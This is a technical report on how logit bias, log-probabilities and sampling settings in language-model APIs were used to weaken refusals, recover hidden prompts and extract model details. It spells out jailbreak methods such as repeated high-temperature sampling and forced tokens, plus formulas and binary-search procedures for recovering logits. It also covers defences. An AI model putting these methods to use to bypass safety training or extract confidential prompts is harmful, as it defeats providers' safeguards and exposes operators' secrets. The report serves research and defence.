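# Logit bias, log-probabilities and sampling controls in model APIs as safety risks

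## What a model API lets its users see and change

Companies sell access to large language models through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let a program send a prompt to a model on the company's machines and receive its output. From 2020 on, some providers also let customers adjust how the model picks each next word, using logit bias and sampling controls, and see how probable each candidate word was, reported as log-probabilities. Developers used these features to vary a model's output, keep certain words out of it or measure how confident the model was.

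Between 2023 and 2025, researchers showed that users could exploit logit bias, log-probabilities and sampling controls to weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, recover hidden prompts, and learn the secret size and last layer of some models. Providers first changed how these features combine, then removed most of them from their reasoning models, which write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers cannot restrict the features in open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the sampling code themselves.

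### From prompt to next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or a piece of one. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, gives examples from GPT-3, the model OpenAI first sold through an API. Its vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens. "Paris" with a space before it and "Paris" without one are different tokens, while the rarer lowercase "paris" after a space is split into two, " par" and "is".

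The model produces text by repeating a single step, which *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes as follows. From all the tokens so far, $p$, the model computes a hidden vector $g_\theta(p)$ of $h$ numbers. It multiplies this vector by its last layer of weights, the projection matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The result, $z = W g_\theta(p)$, contains one raw score per token, and these scores are called logits. The hidden dimension, $h$, is a measure of the model's width and is much smaller than $l$. In Meta's LLaMA models, $h$ runs from 4,096 to 8,192 and $l$ is 32,000.

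The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the step again on the longer text. The draw is the only random step. Scott Logic's *…or what I should have known before I jumped in* (2021) describes the underlying model as a pure function, which gives the same probabilities for the same input.

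Two of the controls act on the logits before the draw. Temperature, $T$, divides them. Logit bias adds a number $b_i$ of the user's choice to the logit of token $i$. With both in place the probability of token $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{(z_i + b_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + b_j)/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ and every $b_i = 0$, this is the ordinary softmax. *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for OpenAI's chat API, says the bias is added to the logits "prior to sampling". It does not specify whether this happens before or after the division by $T$, but the order makes no difference at $T = 1$.

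### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the model gives them logits of 4, 2 and 0.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no bias | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2, no bias | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 1, bias of +3 on C | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Temperature 1, bias of −100 on A | about 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

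At the default settings, C comes up about once in 63 draws. Doubling the temperature halves every gap between logits, so A goes from being about 55 times as likely as C ($e^4$) to about 7 times as likely ($e^2$). The bias of +3 leaves the gap between A and B unchanged and multiplies C's odds against each of them by $e^3$, or about 20. The second and third rows contain the same three numbers because both settings leave the logits one unit apart, but the bias puts C ahead of B. The last row raises C's probability without changing its logit, because removing A divides A's share between B and C in proportion to their existing probabilities.

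A user who wants C can get it by any of these methods, but some are more precise than others. Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more probable at once, and in a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most unlikely ones are nonsense in context. Logit bias raises or lowers the probability of the specific tokens the user names.

Sampling repeatedly also makes C more likely to appear. In ten independent draws, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 15% at the default settings, 61% at temperature 2 and 94% with the bias. OpenAI's API had a parameter for generating many completions of one prompt in a single request.

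Top-k and top-p instead exclude the less likely tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With top-p at 0.9, token A's probability of 0.867 falls just short, so the software keeps A and B, rescales their probabilities to 0.881 and 0.119, and never draws C. Neither setting can make a token more likely than one that was ahead of it, but if a provider's default excludes unlikely tokens, a user can restore them by loosening the setting. OpenAI recommends changing temperature or top-p but not both.

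A single altered token can change everything after it, because the model takes its own output as input at the next step. For the prompt "Once upon a", Scott Logic's developer reported probabilities of 96.45% for " time", 0.67% for " Time" and 0.31% for " midnight". OpenAI's help page for logit bias uses the same prompt with a later model, gpt-3.5-turbo. There, OpenAI banned two tokens for "time" by giving each a bias of −100. The model then continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Poe's *The Raven*, although the request had not asked for a poem.

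Logit bias also works regardless of whether the answer it promotes is good. Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always takes the most likely token. With a bias of −10 on " Paris", the model used the lowercase spelling instead. When Latitude also suppressed " par", the model answered "France is a country".

### Reading the probabilities

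A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and negative for anything lower. In the example at default settings, the logprobs of A, B and C are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143. Logarithms are practical partly because the logprob of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, whereas plain probabilities would need multiplying.

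These three numbers are exactly 2 apart, as the logits were. That holds in general, since a logprob is the logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token:

$$\log P(i) = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The logprobs of two tokens reveal the exact difference between their logits. Only an offset shared by all the logits stays hidden, and it has no effect on the probabilities. A list of logprobs is therefore nearly as informative as the raw logits for the tokens it includes.

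APIs kept the list short. They sorted the tokens by probability and returned the top few, which researchers call a top-K list of logprobs. (The name invites confusion with top-k sampling. One limits what the user sees and the other what the model can produce.)

In OpenAI's early API the list also reflected any bias the user had applied, as Latitude's figures show. Before any bias, the logprob of " Paris" was −0.883, a probability of 41%, and that of " France" was −3.955. After Latitude put a bias of −1 on " Paris" and none on " France", the logprob of " Paris" fell to −1.606 and that of " France" rose to −3.661. The formula predicts −1.58 and −3.65, so the returned numbers are, to within a few hundredths, the logprobs after the bias. A user could therefore push any token in the vocabulary into the short visible list with a large bias, read its logprob there, and subtract the bias.

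### The API from 2020 to early 2024

OpenAI (2020) opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta with a "text in, text out" interface to the GPT-3 models. It gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the weights. The income would pay for research, the models were too large for most customers to run, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, which it could not do with a model already released. The safeguards it described were mostly outside the model. It approved customers and use cases, reviewed each application before launch and cut off those that caused harm, but it did not list refusals trained into the model as a safeguard. Sampling controls therefore had little to undermine, and they became as important for safety as they are now only when providers began to rely on the models themselves to refuse harmful requests.

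The GPT-3 API offered these controls within months of the start of its beta. Latitude's undated post describes the beta as six months old, which places the post around the end of 2020. It also mentions that the company had singled out logit bias as an underused parameter "a few months ago". The post's sample calls set the temperature, request five logprobs and pass a logit bias. Each request could bias up to 300 tokens. Latitude's AI Dungeon used logit bias to let players ban words and to enforce its safe mode.

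An early specification of OpenAI's API, version 1.0.4, lists all the parameters. It is undated, but its sample records run to March 2021, so it dates from that month or later.

| Parameter | Permitted values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| temperature | 0 to 2, default 1 | divides the logits; 0 always takes the top token |
| top_p | 0 to 1, default 1 | limits the draw to the most likely tokens |
| logit_bias | −100 to 100 for each token | adds to the logits of chosen tokens |
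| n | 1 to 128 | sets the number of completions |
| logprobs | 0 to 5 | returns the logprobs of the most likely tokens |
| echo | on or off | returns the prompt along with the completion |

The specification has no top-k sampling parameter. It says that a bias of −100 or 100, the extremes of the range, should result in "a ban or exclusive selection" of the token. Less extreme values need tuning. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a bias of 1 often failed to bring the word "microwave" into a recipe and 10 brought it in too often, so the example uses 5.

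OpenAI's API capped logprobs at five, but at first customers who needed more could write to the company's support address and describe their use case. The API also returned the logprob of the token it sampled, so a response could contain six.

Scott Logic's account of using the API, dated 1 September 2021, confirms most of this but gives the temperature range as 0 to 1. It also reports that users could get logprobs for the prompt's own tokens by combining `echo` with `logprobs`. One request could then return a list of logprobs for every position in a long text.

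Until 18 November 2021, only people OpenAI had admitted could use any of this. That day OpenAI dropped the waitlist, so developers in any supported country could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021).

The chat models that followed also supported logit bias. On 17 October 2023, Microsoft (2023) showed developers how to shorten gpt-3.5-turbo's sentences by changing the bias on full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Logprobs were available for GPT-4 by January 2024 at the latest. That month, Winnie Street and co-workers at Google gave GPT-4 a true-or-false test for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). They used logit bias to get at the candidate words, "True" and "False" in several capitalisations, and compared their logprobs. OpenAI's chat reference now allows lists of up to 20 tokens, up from five,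 while its reference for the older completions endpoint keeps the limit of five. The chat reference also warns that support for parameters can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

Other companies offered parts of the same set. AI21's *Logit bias* describes the feature for its Jurassic-2 models. Carlini and colleagues report that Google's and OpenAI's APIs both combined top-K logprobs with a logit bias before their paper appeared. Google's practice varied, however. Street and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their comparison because its API did not expose logprobs.

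In 2023, before the better-known changes of 2024, OpenAI stopped users from combining echo with logprobs, according to Carlini and colleagues. Users could still use either alone, but they could now see logprobs only for tokens the model generated.

### Changing the output and revealing information

Temperature, top-k, top-p and logit bias, which this report calls sampling controls, change the model's output. Logprobs reveal something about how the model arrived at its output, without changing it.

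In practice the groups overlap, because users can measure how the output responds to a control. With the same three tokens, at temperature 0 and without logprobs, the software returns A every time. If the user gradually raises the bias on C, the output switches from A to C as the bias passes 4, the difference between their logits. Carlini and colleagues based a family of attacks on this idea, using binary search to find the switching point quickly. Such attacks need more queries than reading logprobs does, but they mean that a provider cannot block the second kind of access merely by hiding logprobs.

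Each group still has a characteristic harm, and the sampling controls' is that they can weaken refusals. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, but this training only makes a refusal probable and leaves other answers possible. If A in the example is the first token of a refusal and C is the first token of a compliant answer, the second, third and fourth rows of the table show three ways to get the compliant opening more often without changing the prompt. An input or setting that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models behave like the toy one and continue to comply after such an opening.

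Logprobs typically cause harm by leaking information about the model or its prompt. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report, citing competition and safety, and Google withheld the same details for PaLM-2. But a model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector by a projection matrix, so enough exact logits contain information about both, including the hidden dimension. Logprobs can also expose the prompt, because the probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it. That text often includes instructions that the company running an application has placed before the user's message and does not want the user to read. Reconstructing such text from a model's outputs or output probabilities is called prompt inversion.

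## 2023: changing the sampling settings weakens refusals

In 2023, safety evaluations usually tested each harmful request on a model once, at one temperature and with one random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes this as typical of work with test sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench. The method works only if one reply represents the model's behaviour. A model that refused at the default setting looked safe, although API customers and anyone who had downloaded a model's weights could choose other settings.

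In October 2023, Huang and co-authors challenged this assumption in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They sent harmful requests to open-source chat models, sampling repeatedly with different temperature, top-k and top-p settings. According to the summary in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), changing these settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful replies. The attack did not require a cleverly worded prompt or any change to the model's weights. Huang and co-authors found a much weaker effect on a proprietary model and proposed a change to training as a defence.

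Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, ran the same attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. GPT-4 judged the replies to two sets of harmful requests. In tests without an attack, the model gave harmful answers to between 0 and 1.5% of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. With varied sampling settings, the attack obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of them. On MaliciousInstruct, the set that Huang and co-authors had used, the figure was 84.3%.

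The attack combines new settings with many attempts, so these rates don't mean that a user who raised the temperature once would get a harmful answer more than half the time. The repeated attempts alone can account for much of the success rate. If a model complied with a request in 2% of independent samples, 50 samples would produce at least one compliant answer 64% of the time, while a test that drew a single sample would most likely record a refusal.

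### Why refusals give way

Refusal training leaves compliant openings rare but possible, and raising the temperature makes them much more common. Ignoring other tokens, suppose a model starts its reply with a refusal 99% of the time and with a compliant opening 1% of the time. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the 99-to-1 odds of refusal, reducing them to about 10 to 1, so the compliant opening comes up about 9% of the time.

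That would matter less if the model had a fresh chance to refuse at every later token. Qi and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens. They write the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ as a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. A test at the default setting then finds almost no harmful answers, but if a user gets past the first token, the model is about as likely to finish the answer as it was before safety training.

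Several of Qi and colleagues' experiments support this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to HEx-PHI prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the researchers started the replies of the base model, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, almost as low as the chat model's.

The researchers also compared the trained and base models token by token on harmful answers written by a third model. They measured KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was far higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens supplied, it did so in 57.0%. The model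 avoided harmful content in the remaining 43.0%, so its training still had some effect further into the reply.

Qi and colleagues trace the concentration to the training data. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own replies, doesn't make up for this, because once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening that could be penalised.

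Later work adds explanations based on how models learn. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), early tokens receive a stronger training signal, partly because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) focuses on a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so those later tokens teach the model little. The same tendency makes the model more likely to continue text that is already harmful, and the paper argues that an attacker can exploit this in the middle of a reply as well as at the start.

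*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current language models as shallow and lists attacks on sampling settings among those that target this weakness.

### Selecting tokens directly

A user who can choose particular tokens doesn't have to raise the temperature and rely on chance. In December 2023, *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) showed how effective choosing tokens could be.

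LINT is based on the observation that a harmful answer often remains among a model's less likely continuations even when its most likely reply is a refusal. The method looks for the points where a reply turns into a refusal, forces a less likely token there, and lets the model continue, all without changing the request. A separate model ranks the possible continuations by how well they answer the request, because a low-ranked token can just as easily lead to another refusal or an irrelevant reply.

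Zhang and colleagues tested LINT on seven open-source and three commercial models with 50 harmful questions. It succeeded on 92% of the questions in one round and 98% in five. Two earlier attacks that search for an effective prompt reached 62% and took 10 to 20 times as long. The comparison favours LINT in one respect, because LINT requires the model's scores for possible next tokens and one of the earlier attacks does not. But some commercial APIs supplied these scores in 2023, including OpenAI's for certain models.

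Users of an open-weight model can put any token into the reply with their own code, and a large logit bias lets API users do something similar. Because the bias targets specific tokens, the text can stay coherent, while text sampled at very high temperatures often can't.

LINT needed about three interventions on average to obtain a complete answer of more than 200 tokens. The model wrote nearly all of the answer unaided, which fits the idea that most of the resistance occurs at a few points. The opening isn't always the only such point, since some models began to answer and then declined partway through, and LINT had to intervene again.

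### How much temperature matters by itself

The 2023 experiments combined several settings, used many attempts or controlled tokens directly. Later experiments that varied only temperature mostly found a smaller effect, particularly between 0 and 1.

Some of the evidence on proprietary models comes from Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack from December 2024 that resubmits a harmful request with random alterations until one version works. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the attack's success on text models by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini Pro). Its developers attributed the mostly modest drops to the alterations, which already vary the output a great deal.

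In a test closer to the 2023 attack, the developers also sent each request unaltered 500 times. Based on the ratios they reported, this worked at temperature 1 on roughly 7% of requests for Gemini Pro, 2.5% for GPT-4o and 19% for Claude Sonnet. At temperature 0, the repeats added very little. Random sampling sometimes got past these models' refusals, but much less often than it had with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gap isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the two sets of experiments used different requests, graders and numbers of samples, and the 2023 attack also varied top-k and top-p.

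Temperature has no consistent effect on attacks that already use a carefully constructed prompt. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success by at most 18 percentage points, and different attacks peaked at different temperatures. The test set contained only ten requests, so one changed verdict shifted the success rate by 10 points. The temperature of the model that graded the replies had a larger effect, between 15 and 54 points. Some apparent differences in safety between published studies may therefore come from the grader.

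Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found similarly mixed results on Llama-2-7B. One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 0 to 18% of the time, with no clear temperature trend. Another, which uses log-probabilities to search for an effective prompt, succeeded 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. An ordinary change to the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message, had a larger effect on this second attack than temperature did, raising its success rate from 2% to 58% at temperature 0.

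*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports the smallest changes. It tested nine open models on requests for help with financial misconduct. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success by between −2.5 and +3.4 points. Attack success rose for eight of the nine models, which the paper treats as evidence that randomness increases risk. The direction may be real, but at temperature 0 the models already gave harmful answers to between 53% and 92% of the requests, so most had few refusals that a higher temperature could weaken.

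Averages can also hide changes on individual requests. Larsen gave 876 plain harmful requests to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The grader labelled every reply as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 0, depending on the model, 4.9 to 12.0% of requests received different labels across seeds because of hardware rounding and inconsistent grading. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6 to 23.6%, but the average compliance rate was at its lowest, 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies there may have been too incoherent to count as compliance.

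Those two findings are compatible. A higher temperature can turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, so the average rate of harmful answers stays flat or falls. A user who asks once is then no more likely to get a harmful answer, but someone who asks repeatedly and keeps the best reply benefits from the extra variation. However, Larsen's least stable category was requests for copyrighted text, so part of the instability involves material whose harm is debatable.

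Higher temperatures give a clearer result. Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, including releases from 2026, on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They used sampling methods that keep text coherent by dropping the least likely tokens. When sampled once at temperature 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused at temperature 0. When sampled ten times, they gave at least one coherent answer to between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model.

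If each of those prompts had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in any one sample, 57% of them would lose it at least once in ten samples. The observed shares are lower partly because some of the responses that no longer refused were incoherent, and probably also because the lost refusals were concentrated among borderline prompts. Models also refuse some harmless prompts by mistake, so not every lost refusal was a safety failure. Still, incoherent output at high temperatures used to provide some protection, and better sampling methods have removed part of it.

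Reasoning models also become less safe at higher temperatures. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that the safety score of R1-7B, a small model in DeepSeek's R1 series, fell from 30% to under 20% when the temperature rose to 1.2. Changes to top-p and top-k had no significant effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports tests of two small reasoning models that had received extra safety training. Attacks succeeded markedly more often on one benchmark when the temperature exceeded 0.8, while looser top-p and top-k settings had a milder effect.

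Top-k and top-p can still matter for particular requests. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) systematically searched the replies Llama 3.1 could give under different sampling settings. For 30 of 128 requests, the search found no harmful reply at the default settings but found one immediately after a slight change. The paper suggests that developers probably do safety training at the same defaults, which would make a model look safest at the settings evaluators use. Because this kind of search looks for the worst reply available, it gives little indication of how often a user would encounter it.

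### Defences in training and sampling

If refusals fail because they depend on the first few tokens, training a model to refuse later in its reply as well should make the attack less effective. Qi and colleagues tested this by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came straight after the request. In the other half, it came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which trained the model to break off an answer it had already begun. The researchers also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

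| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The large drops in the first two rows are good evidence that the sampling attack depended on shallow refusals. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, the only measure of general usefulness the researchers reported, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the experiment covered a single small model, and on HEx-PHI the attack still worked on about one request in nine.

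Other training methods also extend refusals deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly each one suppressed harmful text at every position. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, against 3.3 with standard training. The paper links this to better resistance when an attacker supplies the start of the answer, so its evidence on sampling settings is indirect. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* more directly tests latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to stay safe despite the disturbance. Its search found no harmful replies from such a model at the default setting, and found them for only 2.34% of requests under top-k sampling.

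Howard and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the model unchanged. The serving software first generates the start of a reply at temperature 0. If this matches a known form of refusal, the software completes the refusal and returns it. Otherwise it discards that text and samples at the temperature the user requested. At temperature 2, the defence raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added between 2.2% and 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts the model didn't refuse. The defence can't help with harmful requests that the model already answers at temperature 0. It also works only where the provider runs the sampling code, since someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave the check out.

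## 2023: recovering hidden probabilities and hidden prompts

Between November 2023 and March 2024, researchers published several ways to recover a model's full output distribution from an API that returned only five logprobs but also accepted a logit bias. For GPT-3, which has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, five logprobs cover about one in every 10,000 tokens. An attacker can use a full set of probabilities to try to reconstruct a hidden prompt, and can use many such sets to recover part of the model's weights.

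### Binary search on the logit bias

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, described a method that needs no logprobs. It finds the smallest bias that makes a token the output at temperature 0, which equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit.

Suppose a token's logit is 5.3 below the highest. The attacker doubles the bias until the output changes, so 1, 2 and 4 have no effect and 8 does. The gap is therefore between 4 and 8, and the attacker keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range. A bias of 6 changes the output, 5 doesn't, and 5.5 does. Ten such queries shrink the width of the range from 4 to about 0.004. Repeating the search for every token gives every logit relative to the highest, and therefore the full probability distribution, even though the API returns no probabilities.

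The searches can run in parallel, but Carlini and colleagues needed ten queries per logit when they tested this approach, which comes to 320,000 queries for the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. Counting how often each token appears in random samples would be even slower, because most tokens almost never appear.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by biasing many tokens in the same request. The output token must have a biased logit at least as high as all the others, so each reply limits many of the gaps between logits at once. Their best version needed 3.7 queries per logit, and they calculated that no method of this type could need less than half as many. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, Mitka (2024) developed another algorithm that relies on logit bias alone.

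### Correcting a biased probability

In February 2024, a user of OpenAI's API could still use a logit bias to push a token into the top five and read its logprob. Subtracting the bias doesn't give the true logprob, because the bias also changes the sum that softmax divides by. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) needed the true probability to score candidate prompts in a jailbreak search, and gave a formula for it in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*.

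The formula follows from the fact that a bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds against all other tokens combined by $e^b$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{1-p_{\text{biased}}} = e^{b}\,\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}}$$

Solving for the true probability gives

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{e^{b}(1-p_{\text{biased}}) + p_{\text{biased}}}$$

For example, a bias of 6.908 multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$, or about 1,000. If the token's true probability is 0.001, its odds rise from 1:999 to roughly even, and the API returns a probability of about 0.500. The formula then gives 0.500 / (1,000 × 0.500 + 0.500), or about 0.001.

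The bias must be large enough to bring the token into the top five, but not so large that the biased probability comes too close to 1 and rounding destroys the information. With a bias of 20, the same token has a biased probability of 0.999998 to six decimal places, and undoing the bias from that rounded figure gives 0.00103, an error of 3%. Hayase and colleagues chose the bias by estimating the token's logprob and reversing its sign, which brings the biased probability to about 0.5 if the estimate is right. They usually had a good estimate because each candidate prompt differed by one token from a prompt they had already scored. Their first choice of bias worked more than 99% of the time.

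They also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct returned different logprobs for identical requests, even with a fixed random seed. Across 1,000 readings of one eight-token string, the total logprob had a standard deviation of 0.068. This variation was too small to disturb their search, but it limits how precisely an attacker can measure logprobs from a single reading.

### Comparing a token with a reference token

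Carlini and colleagues published their main method in March 2024. It reads two tokens from the same reply. Let $R$ be the most likely token, which serves as the reference, and let $i$ be the token whose logit the attacker wants. After the attacker adds a bias of $B$ to $i$, the API returns these logprobs:

$$y_R = z_R - \log S \qquad\qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log S$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The attacker doesn't know $S$, but it is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

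$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

The paper prints the bias with a minus sign, but its definitions give a plus. The three-token example from earlier confirms this. A bias of +3 on C gives A a probability of 0.665 and C a probability of 0.245, so their logprobs are −0.408 and −1.408. Adding the bias of 3 to their difference of 1 gives 4, the true gap between the logits. Subtracting the bias would give −2, which would wrongly put C ahead of A.

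In a list of five logprobs, one is for the reference token and four are for biased tokens, so each query yields four logits. An attacker can get more from a query by using a large bias to make the model repeat one token and smaller biases to keep four other tokens in the visible list. The API then returns a new list at every repetition. Each repetition lengthens the text, so each list provides logits for a different prompt, and the attack on a model's weights requires logits for many prompts.

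Even an API that shows only the top token's logprob, and allows no bias other than −1, gives away every probability. A bias of −1 on token $t$ reduces that token's share and makes all the others slightly more likely. If the top token's logprob is $y$ before the change and $y'$ after it, then

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\,y-y'}-1}{e^{-1}-1}$$

The paper's main text calls the result a logprob, but the derivation in its appendix shows it is the token's probability. In the three-token example, a bias of −1 on C raises A's probability from 0.8668 to 0.8756. The formula returns 0.0159, which is C's probability at the default settings. Small errors in the readings matter a great deal when the biased token is very unlikely, because the bias then hardly changes the top token's probability.

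Carlini and colleagues compared the methods by counting how many binary digits of the recovered logits agreed with the true ones:

| Method | What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | five logprobs, after the bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Correction formula, extended to five tokens at once | five logprobs, after the bias | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Bias of −1 | one logprob, after the bias | 1.0 | 6.1 |
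| Binary search, one token at a time | the chosen token only | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Search with many biases at once (best version) | the chosen token only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The extended correction formula can in theory recover five logits per query, compared with four using the reference token, but it magnified rounding errors and the researchers had to repeat queries.

Capping the list at five logprobs therefore protected very little, and removing logprobs would have made the attack about 15 times as expensive without stopping it. Every method needed the logit bias. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, which disabled the methods in the first three rows. Hayase and colleagues noted that binary search still worked that May.

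### Why probabilities contain traces of the prompt

Morris and colleagues tested whether next-token probabilities contain enough detail about the earlier text for someone to recover that text. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change at different distances from the replaced word.

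The effect of the swap could fade to almost nothing as the distance grew when measured by KL divergence, which gives most weight to the most likely tokens. But when the researchers compared the probabilities bit by bit at 16-bit precision, they found differences even far from the swap. Much of the information about earlier words was in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never output.

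A short list of logprobs is a poor basis for recovering a prompt. When Morris and colleagues gave their attack only part of the probability distribution, it reconstructed prompts poorly until they restored almost all of it. An attacker who can see logprobs for only the top five tokens needs a method like those above to recover the rest of the distribution.

### Training a model to recover prompts

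Morris and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities it had produced. To train it, they collected 2.33 million prompts, including user requests and system prompts, and ran them through Llama-2 7B and its chat version. The inverter was T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters that takes one text as input and generates another. T5 represents each input word as a vector, so the researchers split the 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 blocks and used a small network to convert each block into such a vector.

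They held back 1% of the prompts for testing. On the chat model, the inverter recovered 23.4% of prompts exactly. Its token F1, a measure of how many tokens the reconstruction and the original have in common, was 75.8 out of 100. On the base model, the figures were 26.6% and 77.8. The researchers also tried 20 requests that asked the model to disclose its prompt. None of these recovered a chat prompt exactly, although the best one recovered 36.5% of the base model's prompts.

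Many of the inexact reconstructions kept the structure of a prompt but lost its details. One original prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The inverter produced a question of the same form about *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. Such a result might be nearly as good as the original for someone trying to copy an application's instructions, but it would be much less useful for finding a name or an account number.

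Scores were also lower when the test prompts or the model differed from those used in training. On two sets of prompts from other sources, exact recovery for the chat model fell to 8.2% and 6.6%. An inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter chat model reached a token F1 of only 43.6 on the 13-billion-parameter version. The experiments limited sequences to 64 tokens, but many commercial system prompts are far longer.

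### Defences against inversion

Morris and colleagues tested three defences on the base model that change the distribution an attacker can observe: temperature, top-k and top-p. Inversion worked best at temperature 1. It got worse at lower temperatures, as the distribution collapsed onto one token, and at higher ones, as the tokens became equally likely. Top-k and top-p also made inversion worse, because they remove the unlikely tokens it depends on. The settings that protected the prompt best also moved the output furthest from the model's normal behaviour.

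The researchers concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and fix the temperature at 0. That advice is incomplete because their own binary search still works under those conditions if the API accepts a logit bias. The advice also depends on ordinary text not revealing the prompt, which later work put in doubt.

### Recovering prompts from ordinary replies

Morris and colleagues had tried training an inverter on the model's text instead of its probabilities, using one reply per prompt, but it never recovered a prompt exactly. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) got much better results with 64 replies per prompt, sampled at temperature 1.5 so that they would differ. They trained their inverter on 30,000 prompts instead of more than two million. On Llama-2 Chat, it recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly, close to the result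 from full probabilities.

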